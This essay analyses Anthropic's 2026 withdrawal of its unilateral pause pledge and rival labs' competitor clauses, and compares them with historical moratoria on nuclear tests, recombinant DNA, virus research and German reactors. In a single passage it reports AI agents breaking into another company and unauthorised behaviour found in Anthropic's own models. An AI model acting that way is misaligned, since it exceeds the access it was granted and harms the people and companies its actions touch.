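| October 2024 | Whenever it lacked adequate safeguards | If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
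| February 2026 | If it had a significant lead, or if all its relevant competitors had strong safety measures | In all other cases |
| April 2026 | As in February, and possibly in other cases | At its own discretion |

Anthropic also narrowed one requirement as it came into force. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it did so because few employees could steal a model and the dangers in question didn't depend much on such theft. Mowshowitz nevertheless lists among the policy's failings that Anthropic changed requirements when they were inconvenient.

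Anthropic dropped the pledge itself on 24 February 2026, after 29 months. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) splits the old commitments in two. Anthropic still promises some safeguards whatever others do, including those it already had. The more demanding ones, such as security against hackers working for governments, became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also promised regular reports on the risk from its models and a public list of non-binding safety goals, on which it would grade itself.

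### What the competitor clauses require

An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the promise to delay. Anthropic will delay if it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. The delay will last until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches their standard. It also promises a serious effort to copy any better safeguard that a competitor uses at similar cost, but does not promise to delay for it.

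These conditions will rarely hold. "Highly capable" means, roughly, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is close. The other commitment applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor has strong safeguards. If five competitors each independently had a 90% chance of having them, the chance that all five did would be only 59%.

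In July 2026 Anthropic clarified its definition of the threshold again. It would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were speeding research up dramatically but the overall rate of progress was constant or slowing because of other obstacles. The company argues that the existing trend would probably continue in that case, and says the threshold has been hard to put into practice. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot rely much on a condition that Anthropic can redefine.

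### The company's reasons

Anthropic's official argument is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do, so if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that an unnamed board member contrasted the new flexibility with tying the company "to the mast".

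Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives a fuller and blunter account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and is married to its president, though he writes in a personal capacity. He says he had pushed for the change for about a year, mainly to correct design flaws.

One flaw was that Anthropic's later safety levels seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought models might reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something with a similar effect.

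Anthropic's own risk assessments also came under pressure, because everyone knew that declaring a model past a threshold could force the company to stop alone. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were below the threshold or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

He also expected some companies close behind Anthropic to treat a pause as an opportunity, and he does not believe that *any* frontier company will slow down much because of a policy like this. If he is right, removing the pledge did little harm, because it would not have worked anyway.

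The removal was a collapse by the test at the start of this section. Anthropic still promises to delay if every relevant competitor is equally careful, which suggests it would have kept more of the old pledge if its rivals had made and honoured the same one. Some of the other changes would have made sense anyway, such as replacing vague future safeguards with goals that staff could reach. The pressure on risk assessments is also a real problem, but crossing a threshold would have hurt Anthropic so much mainly because rivals would have kept going.

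Unusually, Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it had to pause. Kydland and Prescott's reasoning predicts this, because a company that expects to break a promise later, when breaking it will look worse, has good reason to withdraw it early. Karnofsky says he feared that a change at the last possible moment would send a much worse signal to other developers.

### The critics

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and became more positive as they studied it. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking the pledge to pause would have caused more outcry than publishing a report that acknowledges the risk is unacceptable and gives reasons for going ahead. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will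 copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

Mowshowitz is harsher. He thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises, but argues that it should face consequences for breaking them because people had relied on them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, takes a similar view. He says that the old policy was obviously unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it, but that Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that it was binding. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. He now says he meant only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change.

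Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, concedes that the company misjudged how favourable politics would be by 2026. He argues that the new commitments are firmer in one respect, because outsiders can check more of them.

Anthropic almost certainly benefited from the stronger reading. People joined the company, or stopped criticising it, partly because they thought it had promised to stop. The policy had always contained clauses that let the company out of its commitment, but a reader who asked employees about them would have been reassured.

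*The MisAnthropic Statement* renewed the criticism on 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while using safety as a brand, and says it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". According to The Next Web, the organisers cite the February decision. The Center for AI Safety announced its support in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The signers include Steven Pinker and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, as well as Geoffrey Irving, who has defended unilateral pauses, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development.

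Anthropic announced and explained the February change and recorded it in a public changelog, so "quietly" is an unfair description of it. The word fits the smaller revisions better, though Anthropic listed those as well.

### Pausing without a promise

The pledge led to no publicly known pause in the 29 months it was in force. Within a year of withdrawing it, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, paused some RL for several weeks and delayed its next pretraining run. People can read this sequence in at least three ways.

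Karnofsky's supporters can say that Anthropic's caution never came from its promise. The company was free to choose, and it stopped when it saw a reason and restarted once it had made repairs. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind thought no single company could slow down without regulation. On this view, that was too pessimistic, because OpenAI stopped some training on its own about six months later.

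Sceptics can argue that a company free to choose will choose pauses that cost it little. Karnofsky thought the old policy might require a pause of years, whereas Anthropic has so far given up weeks. Lifland estimates that the winter delay sets dangerous capabilities back by two or three days. In April 2026, Mowshowitz promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. A six-week delay to one stage of training hardly meets that standard, although a commenter under StanislavKrym's post argues that moving so many researchers to safety work makes it more than a delay.

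The pauses may instead have had little to do with the policy, since Anthropic was under pressure that might have led it to pause with or without the pledge. Between February and November, AI agents broke into another company, and Anthropic found unauthorised behaviour in its own models and prepared to sell shares to the public. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters stood outside its headquarters on the day of the listing.

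The winter delay is the most informative episode because it resembles what Anthropic had pledged to do. The company postponed training until its safeguards were better, with rivals close behind and no incident forcing the delay. That counts against the claim that competition makes *any* such restraint impossible. But Anthropic chose the standard itself, hasn't published it, and expects to meet it in weeks. The old pledge covered the case where safeguards would take years and rivals would overtake the company in the meantime, and nothing in 2026 has tested whether Anthropic would hold back under those conditions.

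The sceptics have the better reading of the evidence so far. Anthropic has shown that it will pause when it has little to lose by doing so, but pauses are mostly at risk of collapse when a developer has a lot to lose.

Anthropic's own position on costly pauses has changed less than its behaviour suggests. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic proposes that leading laboratories slow down or pause together, and says that one laboratory stopping alone would accomplish much less. The LessWrong post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* objects, much as Irving does, that this overlooks many of the effects a pause by one company might have. Nobody has much evidence about how large those effects would be.

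### Competitor clauses at other companies

Other developers' policies took rivals' behavior into account before Anthropic's 2026 revision. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could relax its safeguards if it confirmed that another developer had released a dangerously capable system without comparable ones. The change could not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI would have to acknowledge it publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards partly as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Companies revise these documents often, so the wording may since have changed.

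OpenAI's clause is stricter in one respect than the one Anthropic adopted in 2026. OpenAI would have to wait for a rival to act and verify that it had, while Anthropic can act first unless it has a significant lead or evidence that the others are careful. Under either clause, one careless developer can lower the standard for the rest.

The pattern extends beyond these companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, before it dropped the pledge. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let their standards weaken together. Most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing, and left unclear who had the final say. Some had weakened their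 commitments without clearly explaining why.

Outsiders can't tell when a vague promise has collapsed. A company that says it "may consider" a pause keeps its word even if it considers one briefly and carries on. Anthropic's old pledge drew so much anger partly because it was specific enough that it could clearly be broken.

The law adds only a little pressure to keep safety pledges. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, but what counts as a violation is unclear. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Fear of fines may also lead companies to promise less. Other kinds of pledges have weakened too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes companies that once broadly prohibited military uses of their models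 and now work with armed forces.

### Can an exit make restraint last longer?

Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argue in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) that an escape clause can make a trade agreement more durable, whereas the collapse argument treats every exit as a weakness. Governments that agree to cut tariffs can't foresee when a surge in imports will bankrupt factories and anger voters. An escape clause lets a government raise a tariff temporarily without leaving the agreement. This makes governments more willing to sign, and the agreement can survive a crisis that would otherwise have broken it.

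An escape clause in a trade agreement has to carry a penalty for using it, such as compensation to trading partners. Without one, governments use the clause whenever a lobby complains. If the penalty is too high, they leave the agreement instead.

Suppose the pressure to restart becomes overwhelming in 5% of months. Without an escape clause, each such month ends the pause for good. If a clause lets participants briefly resume some work, and they return to the pause four times out of five, the monthly risk of a permanent end falls to 1%. The chance that the pause survives a year then rises from 54% to 89%.

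Getting AI companies to return to a pause is the difficult part. A government can restore a tariff to its old level, but a company can't unlearn what it discovered during two months of training. The agreement could require the company to lock away any new model, as OpenAI did with one research prototype, but the staff would still remember what worked.

Anthropic's history also shows what happens when changing a rule is easier than using its exception. Under its 2024 policy, if the company lowered its safeguards because of a rival, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own, and press the US government to act. METR's original description of such policies, which Karnofsky quotes, set the stricter condition that a company tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic took neither step, because it rewrote the policy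 first. Karnofsky defends the rewrite partly by predicting that nobody would have reacted to the admission, so using the exception would have taught other developers that they could scrap their commitments too.

In a trade agreement, the other members can insist on compensation and refuse to change the rules. A company that makes a promise only to itself has no partner who can do this. An escape clause is therefore more likely to strengthen an agreement between several developers, or between the United States and China, than to strengthen a unilateral pledge.

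Supporters of reversible pauses also reply that a developer able to restart quickly has more time to check whether an alarm is real. With a four-month lead, a developer that needs two weeks to restart can spend up to three and a half months checking a report about a rival, while one that needs four months must act on the first rumour. Suppose alarms that would end the pause arrive in 10% of months, and a developer with time to check can dismiss three-quarters of them. The monthly risk of the pause ending then falls to 2.5%, and its chance of lasting a year rises from 28% to 74%.

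This reply works well against rumours but poorly against real progress, because an investigation would only confirm that the rival has caught up. A quick restart also helps only if managers choose to wait, and investors or politicians may not let them. So the ability to restart quickly probably makes a pause more robust while the developer still has a lead, but offers little protection once that lead is gone.

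### When a failed pause leaves things worse

In the calculations so far, the only loss from a failed pause is whatever was given up to carry it out. Karnofsky has argued that a failed pause could do further harm. In 2023, before he joined Anthropic, he said he would have the whole world pause if it were up to him, but he worried about partial pauses. A temporary ban on large training runs might leave companies free to buy chips and improve their methods. If the ban then ended because people felt its supporters had raised a false alarm, progress could be much faster than if nobody had paused, and the international race more intense.

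In his 2026 essay, Karnofsky applies this worry to a single company. He expects a long "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that its models are safe but can't convince others that they are dangerous. For example, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could not argue convincingly that the danger they address was still small. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that stopped in that zone would look deluded, and that its rivals would be energised and would probably find it easier to raise money and hire.

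Let *k* be the extra loss when a pause collapses. The net gain in the worked example becomes

20*d*(1 − *q*) − *c* − *kq*

With *d* at 0.5, *c* at 4 and *k* at 5, the pause stops being worthwhile when *q* exceeds 0.4 instead of 0.6. If the monthly risk of collapse is 5%, a pause that yields information only at the end is worthwhile for up to about 10 months, down from 18. A developer that takes Karnofsky's warning seriously should therefore prefer shorter pauses, or restrict chip purchases during a long one so that less computing power has accumulated if the pause collapses.

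He writes that stopping alone could be a good idea in some future circumstances, but that he can't define them well enough in advance to promise it. He was also writing in February, before the break-in at Hugging Face changed some of what he was describing. After a public accident, OpenAI didn't need to prove that its models could cause harm, and its closest competitor paused some work instead of rushing ahead. In September the heads of several leading developers called for a slower pace.

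Anthropic's winter delay is more open to the charge because it follows no public accident. If the company restarts without saying which weaknesses it found and repaired, sceptics may conclude there was never much to fear, which would make the next warning harder to believe.

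## Moratoria in weapons and science that broke, ended or lasted

The AI pauses of 2026 were too short to test restraint under lasting pressure, but governments and scientists in other fields have maintained temporary halts for months or years, with very different outcomes. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 and resumed in 1961. The United States began a nine-month halt in 1992 and has not exploded a nuclear weapon since. Biologists paused certain genetic experiments in 1974 and later resumed them under new rules. The US government stopped funding some virus research in 2014 and resumed three years later. Germany ordered a three-month shutdown of its oldest nuclear reactors in 2011 and never restarted them.

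### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

On 22 August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear tests for one year from the start of talks on a test ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Britain made a similar offer, and the talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. There was no signed agreement, only separate public promises that each government could withdraw. The American weapons laboratories rushed to test before the talks began, setting off 37 devices in Nevada between mid-September and 30 October. Announcing the start date of an AI pause in advance would give developers the same reason to rush.

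The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. Eisenhower disclosed the tests on 7 November in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958). He considered the United States released from its offer but kept to it for the time being, and the Soviet tests stopped. The halt survived a violation in its first week, probably because both sides had just finished a large series and had little ready to test.

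The halt was first due to end in October 1959, and Eisenhower later extended it to 31 December. The Pentagon spent the year preparing to resume tests. In *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*, McElroy describes his orders as defence secretary to prepare a small test series for February 1960 at the earliest and a larger one, partly overseas, by the middle of that year. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* reports almost no public argument about the halt for twelve months, until Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York said on television that the country must not fall behind and should test underground.

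Two days before the moratorium expired, Eisenhower declared the United States "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" but promised to announce any resumption first (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*). He said weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. Some of these experiments came close to being nuclear tests, though American officials did not count them as such. Los Alamos secretly used conventional explosives to set off small amounts of fissile material, with each experiment releasing less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT.

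From January 1960 the American halt had no end date, and the United States had promised only to give notice before resuming tests. The halt still lasted another 20 months, because neither superpower wanted the blame for going first while fallout frightened people all over the world.

France had never joined the testing moratorium. It exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960, with a yield of about 70 kilotons, more than four times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and tested three more times by April 1961. The Soviet Union had promised not to test unless the Western powers did, and from the spring of 1961 its negotiators warned that French tests might force it to resume. This argument was convenient, since the French were years behind and the Americans learned little from their tests. But it had some basis, because France was an American ally and the moratorium had no rule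 about allies.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Pentagon argued that the halt in testing was delaying new weapons and endangering the country, while Secretary of State Dean Rusk and President John F. Kennedy had doubts about ending it, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The department's *August 1961* list of documents shows that by 18 August an American negotiator was writing about a possible announcement on resuming tests. The National Security Archive (2003) attributes the end of the moratorium to pressure for tests on both sides.

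The Soviet Union was the first to resume testing. The physicist Andrei Sakharov later recalled that Nikita Khrushchev told the weapons scientists on 10 July that they would test again in the autumn. Sakharov passed him a note saying that new tests would mainly help the Americans, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. Moscow announced the resumption on 30 August, two and a half weeks after East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall. American intelligence learned of the broadcast early enough for officials to start drafting a reply, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* describes, but too late to do anything about it. The first test took place on 1 September, and more than 50 others followed in the next two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at about 50 megatons.

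Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place ten days later. The United States needed nearly eight months, until April 1962, to be ready to test in the atmosphere. The Soviet government had prepared to test before it gave notice, which is the weakness in withdrawal clauses described earlier.

By the standard used for AI pauses, this moratorium collapsed. It ended without the treaty it was meant to make room for, and nobody had shown that tests had become less harmful. It still did some good, because the superpowers put no new fallout into the air for almost three years, though their tests in 1961 and 1962 then released a great deal of it in a short time.

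The halt also made it harder for negotiators to learn how well a test ban could be monitored. In August 1958 an international conference of experts had agreed on a system for detecting secret underground tests. Secretary of State Christian Herter later pointed out, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, that the experts had judged the system largely on the evidence of a single underground explosion. The October tests in Nevada then suggested that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. More test explosions would have improved the estimate, but the moratorium forbade them. Koh and Sanguanmoo's distinction between learning by waiting and learning by doing fits this case well.

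### The readiness safeguards of 1963

American officials concluded that they should not again rely on promises nobody could check. In October 1961 Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to Rusk to oppose another "uncontrolled moratorium", as the State Department's *October 1961* document list puts it. Kennedy drew on the same experience when he later claimed that scientists can't stay on standby for years.

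The treaty that the three governments signed on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where other countries could detect them fairly easily. It left underground tests alone. The Joint Chiefs supported it on four conditions, which the administration accepted and which helped to win a Senate vote of 80 to 19:

- an ambitious programme of underground tests;
- modern weapons laboratories, with enough interesting work to attract and keep good scientists;
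- the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty;
- better means of detecting violations.

The military kept a test base ready on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific and converted aircraft into flying laboratories for measuring explosions. Scientists at Los Alamos and elsewhere kept in practice by using the aircraft to observe solar eclipses.

These safeguards combined the option-value argument with the collapse argument. Sceptics accepted restraint because the country could quickly end it, and a Soviet leader who considered repeating 1961 would have expected an American response within months or less. The treaty also let both sides keep testing underground. The United States carried out 828 underground tests in Nevada up to 1992, most of them after the treaty, so the safeguards protected a limit on where governments tested much more than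 on what they learned. A comparable AI agreement might ban the most dangerous kind of training and protect budgets for everything else. It would be easier to sign than a complete halt but would slow the arms race much less.

### The American test moratorium since 1992

The next important halt began on 6 August 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to follow. President Ronald Reagan refused. Von Hippel writes in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019) that Gorbachev extended the halt through 1986 before the Soviet military forced him to allow tests again. This closely fits the argument that restraint collapses under pressure, but von Hippel adds that the halt had a substantial effect on Western opinion. Gorbachev declared another one-year halt in October 1991, which Boris Yeltsin continued after the Soviet Union dissolved. President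 François Mitterrand of France also stopped testing, apparently to the surprise of his own military, according to *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021).

This time Congress reciprocated. The Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* reported that the Senate voted 68 to 26 to stop American tests for nine months, with 17 Republicans in favour and President George H. W. Bush against. Bush reluctantly signed the law in October 1992. After the nine months, it allowed up to 15 tests for specific safety and reliability problems. From 30 September 1996, it banned all tests unless another country tested.

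The moratorium on nuclear tests was due to end in July 1993, and the laboratories asked the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to approve all 15 tests on their list. A hole 1,600 feet deep had already been dug in the desert for one of them. O'Leary, who had no background in nuclear weapons, astonished her staff by asking for a review instead of signing.

Von Hippel, a physicist who opposed testing, took part in the review, so his account is not impartial. He and Ray Kidder, a retired weapons designer, argued that the tests did not meet the law's conditions. A safety test had to involve adding a specific safety feature to an existing warhead. The only new feature available was a less sensitive explosive for submarine missiles, which the Navy had already rejected. A reliability test required the president to certify a vital need, and the laboratories did not seem to doubt any particular warhead.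 Two other advisers favoured testing for political reasons. One of them thought the laboratory directors would support a permanent ban only if they got their tests first.

Then, as von Hippel remembers it, the head of one laboratory said the laboratories could agree with O'Leary if they received as much money for not testing as they had for testing. The defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs still disagreed with her, but President Bill Clinton took her side. The administration dropped a compromise plan for nine tests after opposition in Congress, according to Down To Earth's *US abandons plans to test weapons*, and on 3 July 1993 Clinton extended the halt for at least 15 months. He said the arsenal was safe and reliable, and that testing would push other countries to test too.

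He also threatened to prepare for new tests if another country broke the moratorium. China broke it on 5 October. The White House (1993) ordered preparations for possible tests in 1994, but said the decision to test would also depend on how much tests would improve the weapons' safety and reliability and on progress towards a treaty. China tested eight times before it stopped in July 1996, and France resumed testing and carried out six tests. The United States, Russia and Britain did not resume testing.

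This is the best evidence in the five cases against the idea that a rival's progress always ends a reversible halt. The halt lasted for three reasons. The United States had already carried out 1,054 tests, more than half of the world's total, and a new round by everyone would have taught the others more. Russia did not want to pay for tests. The laboratories received a replacement, the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which maintains warheads with computer simulation, lasers and experiments that stop short of a chain reaction, and the White House protected a budget of at least $3.6 billion a year for it. The halt reduced American military capability very little, but it was expensive. By 2019, von Hippel notes, weapons spending was well above Cold War levels, although the number of operational warheads had fallen by about 80%.

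The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, was meant to replace the national moratoria. The U.S. Senate rejected it in 1999 by 48 votes to 51, and it has never entered into force. The American law's prohibition on testing ended when another country tested after September 1996, as India and Pakistan both did in 1998. North Korea conducted six tests between 2006 and 2017. The American moratorium continues as a policy that each president has chosen to keep, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). The pause was originally set for nine months and has lasted 34 years, most of them without legal force.

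The testing moratorium is also slow to reverse. Since 1993 the official goal has been to be ready to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision. Safety and environmental rules account for more of that time than equipment does, and a president could waive them by declaring an emergency. With a two-year delay, a test can't be a quick response to bad news, which supports the earlier point that a slow restart reduces the temptation to resume.

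### Where the test moratorium stands after October 2025

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump said it was appropriate to resume nuclear testing "with others doing testing" (Arms Control Association, *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*, 2025). Three days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests would involve "noncritical explosions", meaning no nuclear blast (Madhani, *Trump's nuclear weapons tests will involve 'noncritical explosions,' not atomic blasts*, 2025). The United States had done such experiments throughout the moratorium. Russian President Vladimir Putin asked officials for proposals on preparing Russia's own tests.

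As of November 2026, the United States had not resumed explosive nuclear testing. Wright said in May that there was no need to, though the president could choose otherwise (Salem, 2026). But the government's language has become harsher. In August, Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, argued that suspected Chinese tests justify preparing to resume testing (Salem, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*). In October, the US mission to the United Nations called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty" (quoted in Arms Control Association, *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization*, 2026).

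The main accusation is that China set off a nuclear explosion in June 2020 equivalent to 10 tons of TNT, about one fifteen-hundredth of the Hiroshima bomb. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Senator Tom Cotton says the CIA believes both China and Russia have carried out tests with some nuclear yield. Both countries deny it. The international monitoring network and other seismic stations recorded something on the day of the alleged explosion, but their data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Inspectors could visit the site at short notice if the treaty were in force, but it isn't, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

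Nobody can currently tell whether the alleged test was a false alarm. In September the NNSA (2026), the agency that looks after American warheads, set off a conventional explosion underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear explosions. American officials also told reporters that they had been talking quietly with China about the alleged test. Senior Chinese officials denied reports that China had proposed mutual visits to weapons laboratories.

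The arguments against resuming tests are much the same as in 1993. The experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that other countries would follow an American test with their own and use the chance to catch up. Resuming tests also faces substantial opposition in Congress and among the public. The moratorium looks more fragile than at any time since it began, but so far suspected cheating by rival countries has changed what American officials say about testing but not what they do.

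### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some worried about putting genes from a cancer virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974, 11 American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They set no end date, but asked researchers to wait until somebody had evaluated the hazards or found ways to keep the new molecules from spreading. They also called for an international meeting early the next year.

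The pressure came from the scientists themselves, who were impatient to use the most exciting technique in biology. Several laboratories were ready, but as far as anyone knows, they all waited. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California. Some prominent researchers, including James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to lift the halt without much regulation. Lawyers at the meeting reminded them that a laboratory could be liable if somebody fell ill. On the last day, most participants agreed to let most of the work resume, with precautions that increased with the estimated danger, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this agreement into binding guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976.

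The pause had delayed the deferred experiments by seven months when the Asilomar meeting took place, and some were delayed longer because the guidelines required weakened bacteria that took time to develop. Scientists learned little about the hazards during the pause. They had almost no measurements at Asilomar and set the precautions by judgement. As later experiments under the rules produced reassuring evidence, the NIH relaxed the guidelines, starting in the late 1970s. The pause was useful mainly because it gave people time to agree on a rule they could adjust, which makes it close to an adaptive speed limit that started at zero.

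Competition came after the halt and immediately tested the rules. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it, and later said it had destroyed the results. Genentech, a new company in the same race, assembled its insulin genes chemically, which largely avoided the restrictions on natural human DNA. The halt might not have held if such a commercial race had begun three years earlier.

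### Virus experiments, 2014 to 2017

In 2011 two research teams announced that they had changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Work that gives a virus new abilities is called gain-of-function research. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year.

The government began its own pause after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu in the summer of 2014 and NIH staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. On 17 October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause had no end date and would last until the government adopted a policy on such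 work.

Researchers objected that the order also covered useful work, such as adapting the MERS virus to mice to test treatments. The NIH initially stopped 21 projects but later allowed about half to continue. A consulting firm produced a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages, and an advisory board concluded that only a small part of the research needed extra oversight. On 19 December 2017, after 38 months, the government lifted the pause and introduced a review of proposed experiments that might create a pandemic virus.

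The pause on gain-of-function funding did well on paper by the standard set for the AI pauses, since it had a question, a study and a condition for ending. But it lasted 38 months, a long time for a pause on a couple of dozen projects, and it never applied to privately funded research or to other countries. The review that replaced it covered only a handful of projects in the following years, which critics took as a sign that its definition was too narrow. The review didn't settle the matter either, and in May 2025 Trump ordered a new halt in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a stricter policy was ready.

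### German reactors, 2011

In the autumn of 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's 17 nuclear reactors by an average of 12 years, weakening a phase-out that an earlier government had made law in 2002. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan. Three days later Merkel suspended the extension for three months. The seven oldest reactors went offline, and an eighth, already out of service, stayed off.

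In this case the pressure was to continue the pause. Large crowds demonstrated against nuclear power, and on 27 March Merkel's party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. The government had asked two commissions for reports. The Reactor Safety Commission found that German plants were better protected against floods and power cuts than Fukushima, but the government followed the ethics commission, which recommended giving up nuclear power within ten years. On 30 June parliament voted, with 513 of 600 votes in favour, to keep the eight reactors closed and shut the other nine in stages by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the gas shortage after Russia invaded Ukraine.

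A court later ruled that the order to shut one of the plants had been unlawful, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay the power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation for the phase-out. Burning coal and gas to replace some of the lost electricity harmed health and the climate.

People who fear that an AI pause would never end can fairly cite this case, although the moratorium did not create the opposition to nuclear power. Most Germans had wanted a phase-out for years, and the law had required one until a few months before. The three months gave Merkel a way to change her mind. A technical finding that the plants were fairly safe made little difference to the result, so even if an AI pause produces information, that information may not decide what happens next.

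### Why some held and one broke

| | Rivalry | Could others see cheating? | Cost of waiting | Public support | What replaced the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Intense | Large tests yes, small underground ones often not | High, since both sides were developing new warheads | Wide fear of fallout, but Soviet leaders faced no voters | Nothing at first, then a partial treaty |
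| US tests since 1992 | Weak at first, stronger now | All but very small tests | Low for the United States | Strong in Congress | Maintenance without tests, and a treaty not in force |
| Recombinant DNA | Between laboratories | Not easily, until they published | Months of delay | Mainly among scientists | Adjustable guidelines |
| Virus experiments | Modest | The funder could check its grants | Delay to about 20 projects | Little public attention, scientists divided | A review process |
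| German reactors | None that mattered | Yes | Lost electricity and profits | Very strong | A permanent phase-out |
| AI companies, 2026 | Intense | Large data centres yes, methods and small runs no | Low for weeks, high for many months | Majorities for slowing down | Mostly the companies' own rules |

The nuclear testing halt that broke in 1961 differed from the American halt that lasted in the 1990s in what each side thought it would lose by waiting. In 1961 the Soviet government had new weapons to try out, and the American military feared falling behind. By 1993 the Americans already knew most of what tests could teach them. Rivalry alone does not explain why one halt broke and others lasted, since the United States held back in the 1990s while China and France tested 14 times.

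The ability to detect cheating mattered less than one might expect. The Soviet Union ended the first moratorium openly, with a radio announcement and the biggest bomb in history. Monitoring would not have prevented that, because it only exposes secret violations. The biologists of 1974 kept their promise without inspectors. They depended on each other for jobs, grants and publication, and nobody could win a prize for an experiment that had to remain secret. Monitoring does matter when suspicion builds up over years, as the argument about a 10-ton explosion shows.

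Having something to replace a moratorium seems to help a good deal. The DNA and virus halts ended in rules that let most of the work go on, so researchers had a reason to wait for them. The American weapons laboratories received money and new machines in place of tests. When Eisenhower's moratorium expired in 1959, he had nothing to replace it with. But the causation may partly run the other way, since people agree on rules more easily when they have little to fight over.

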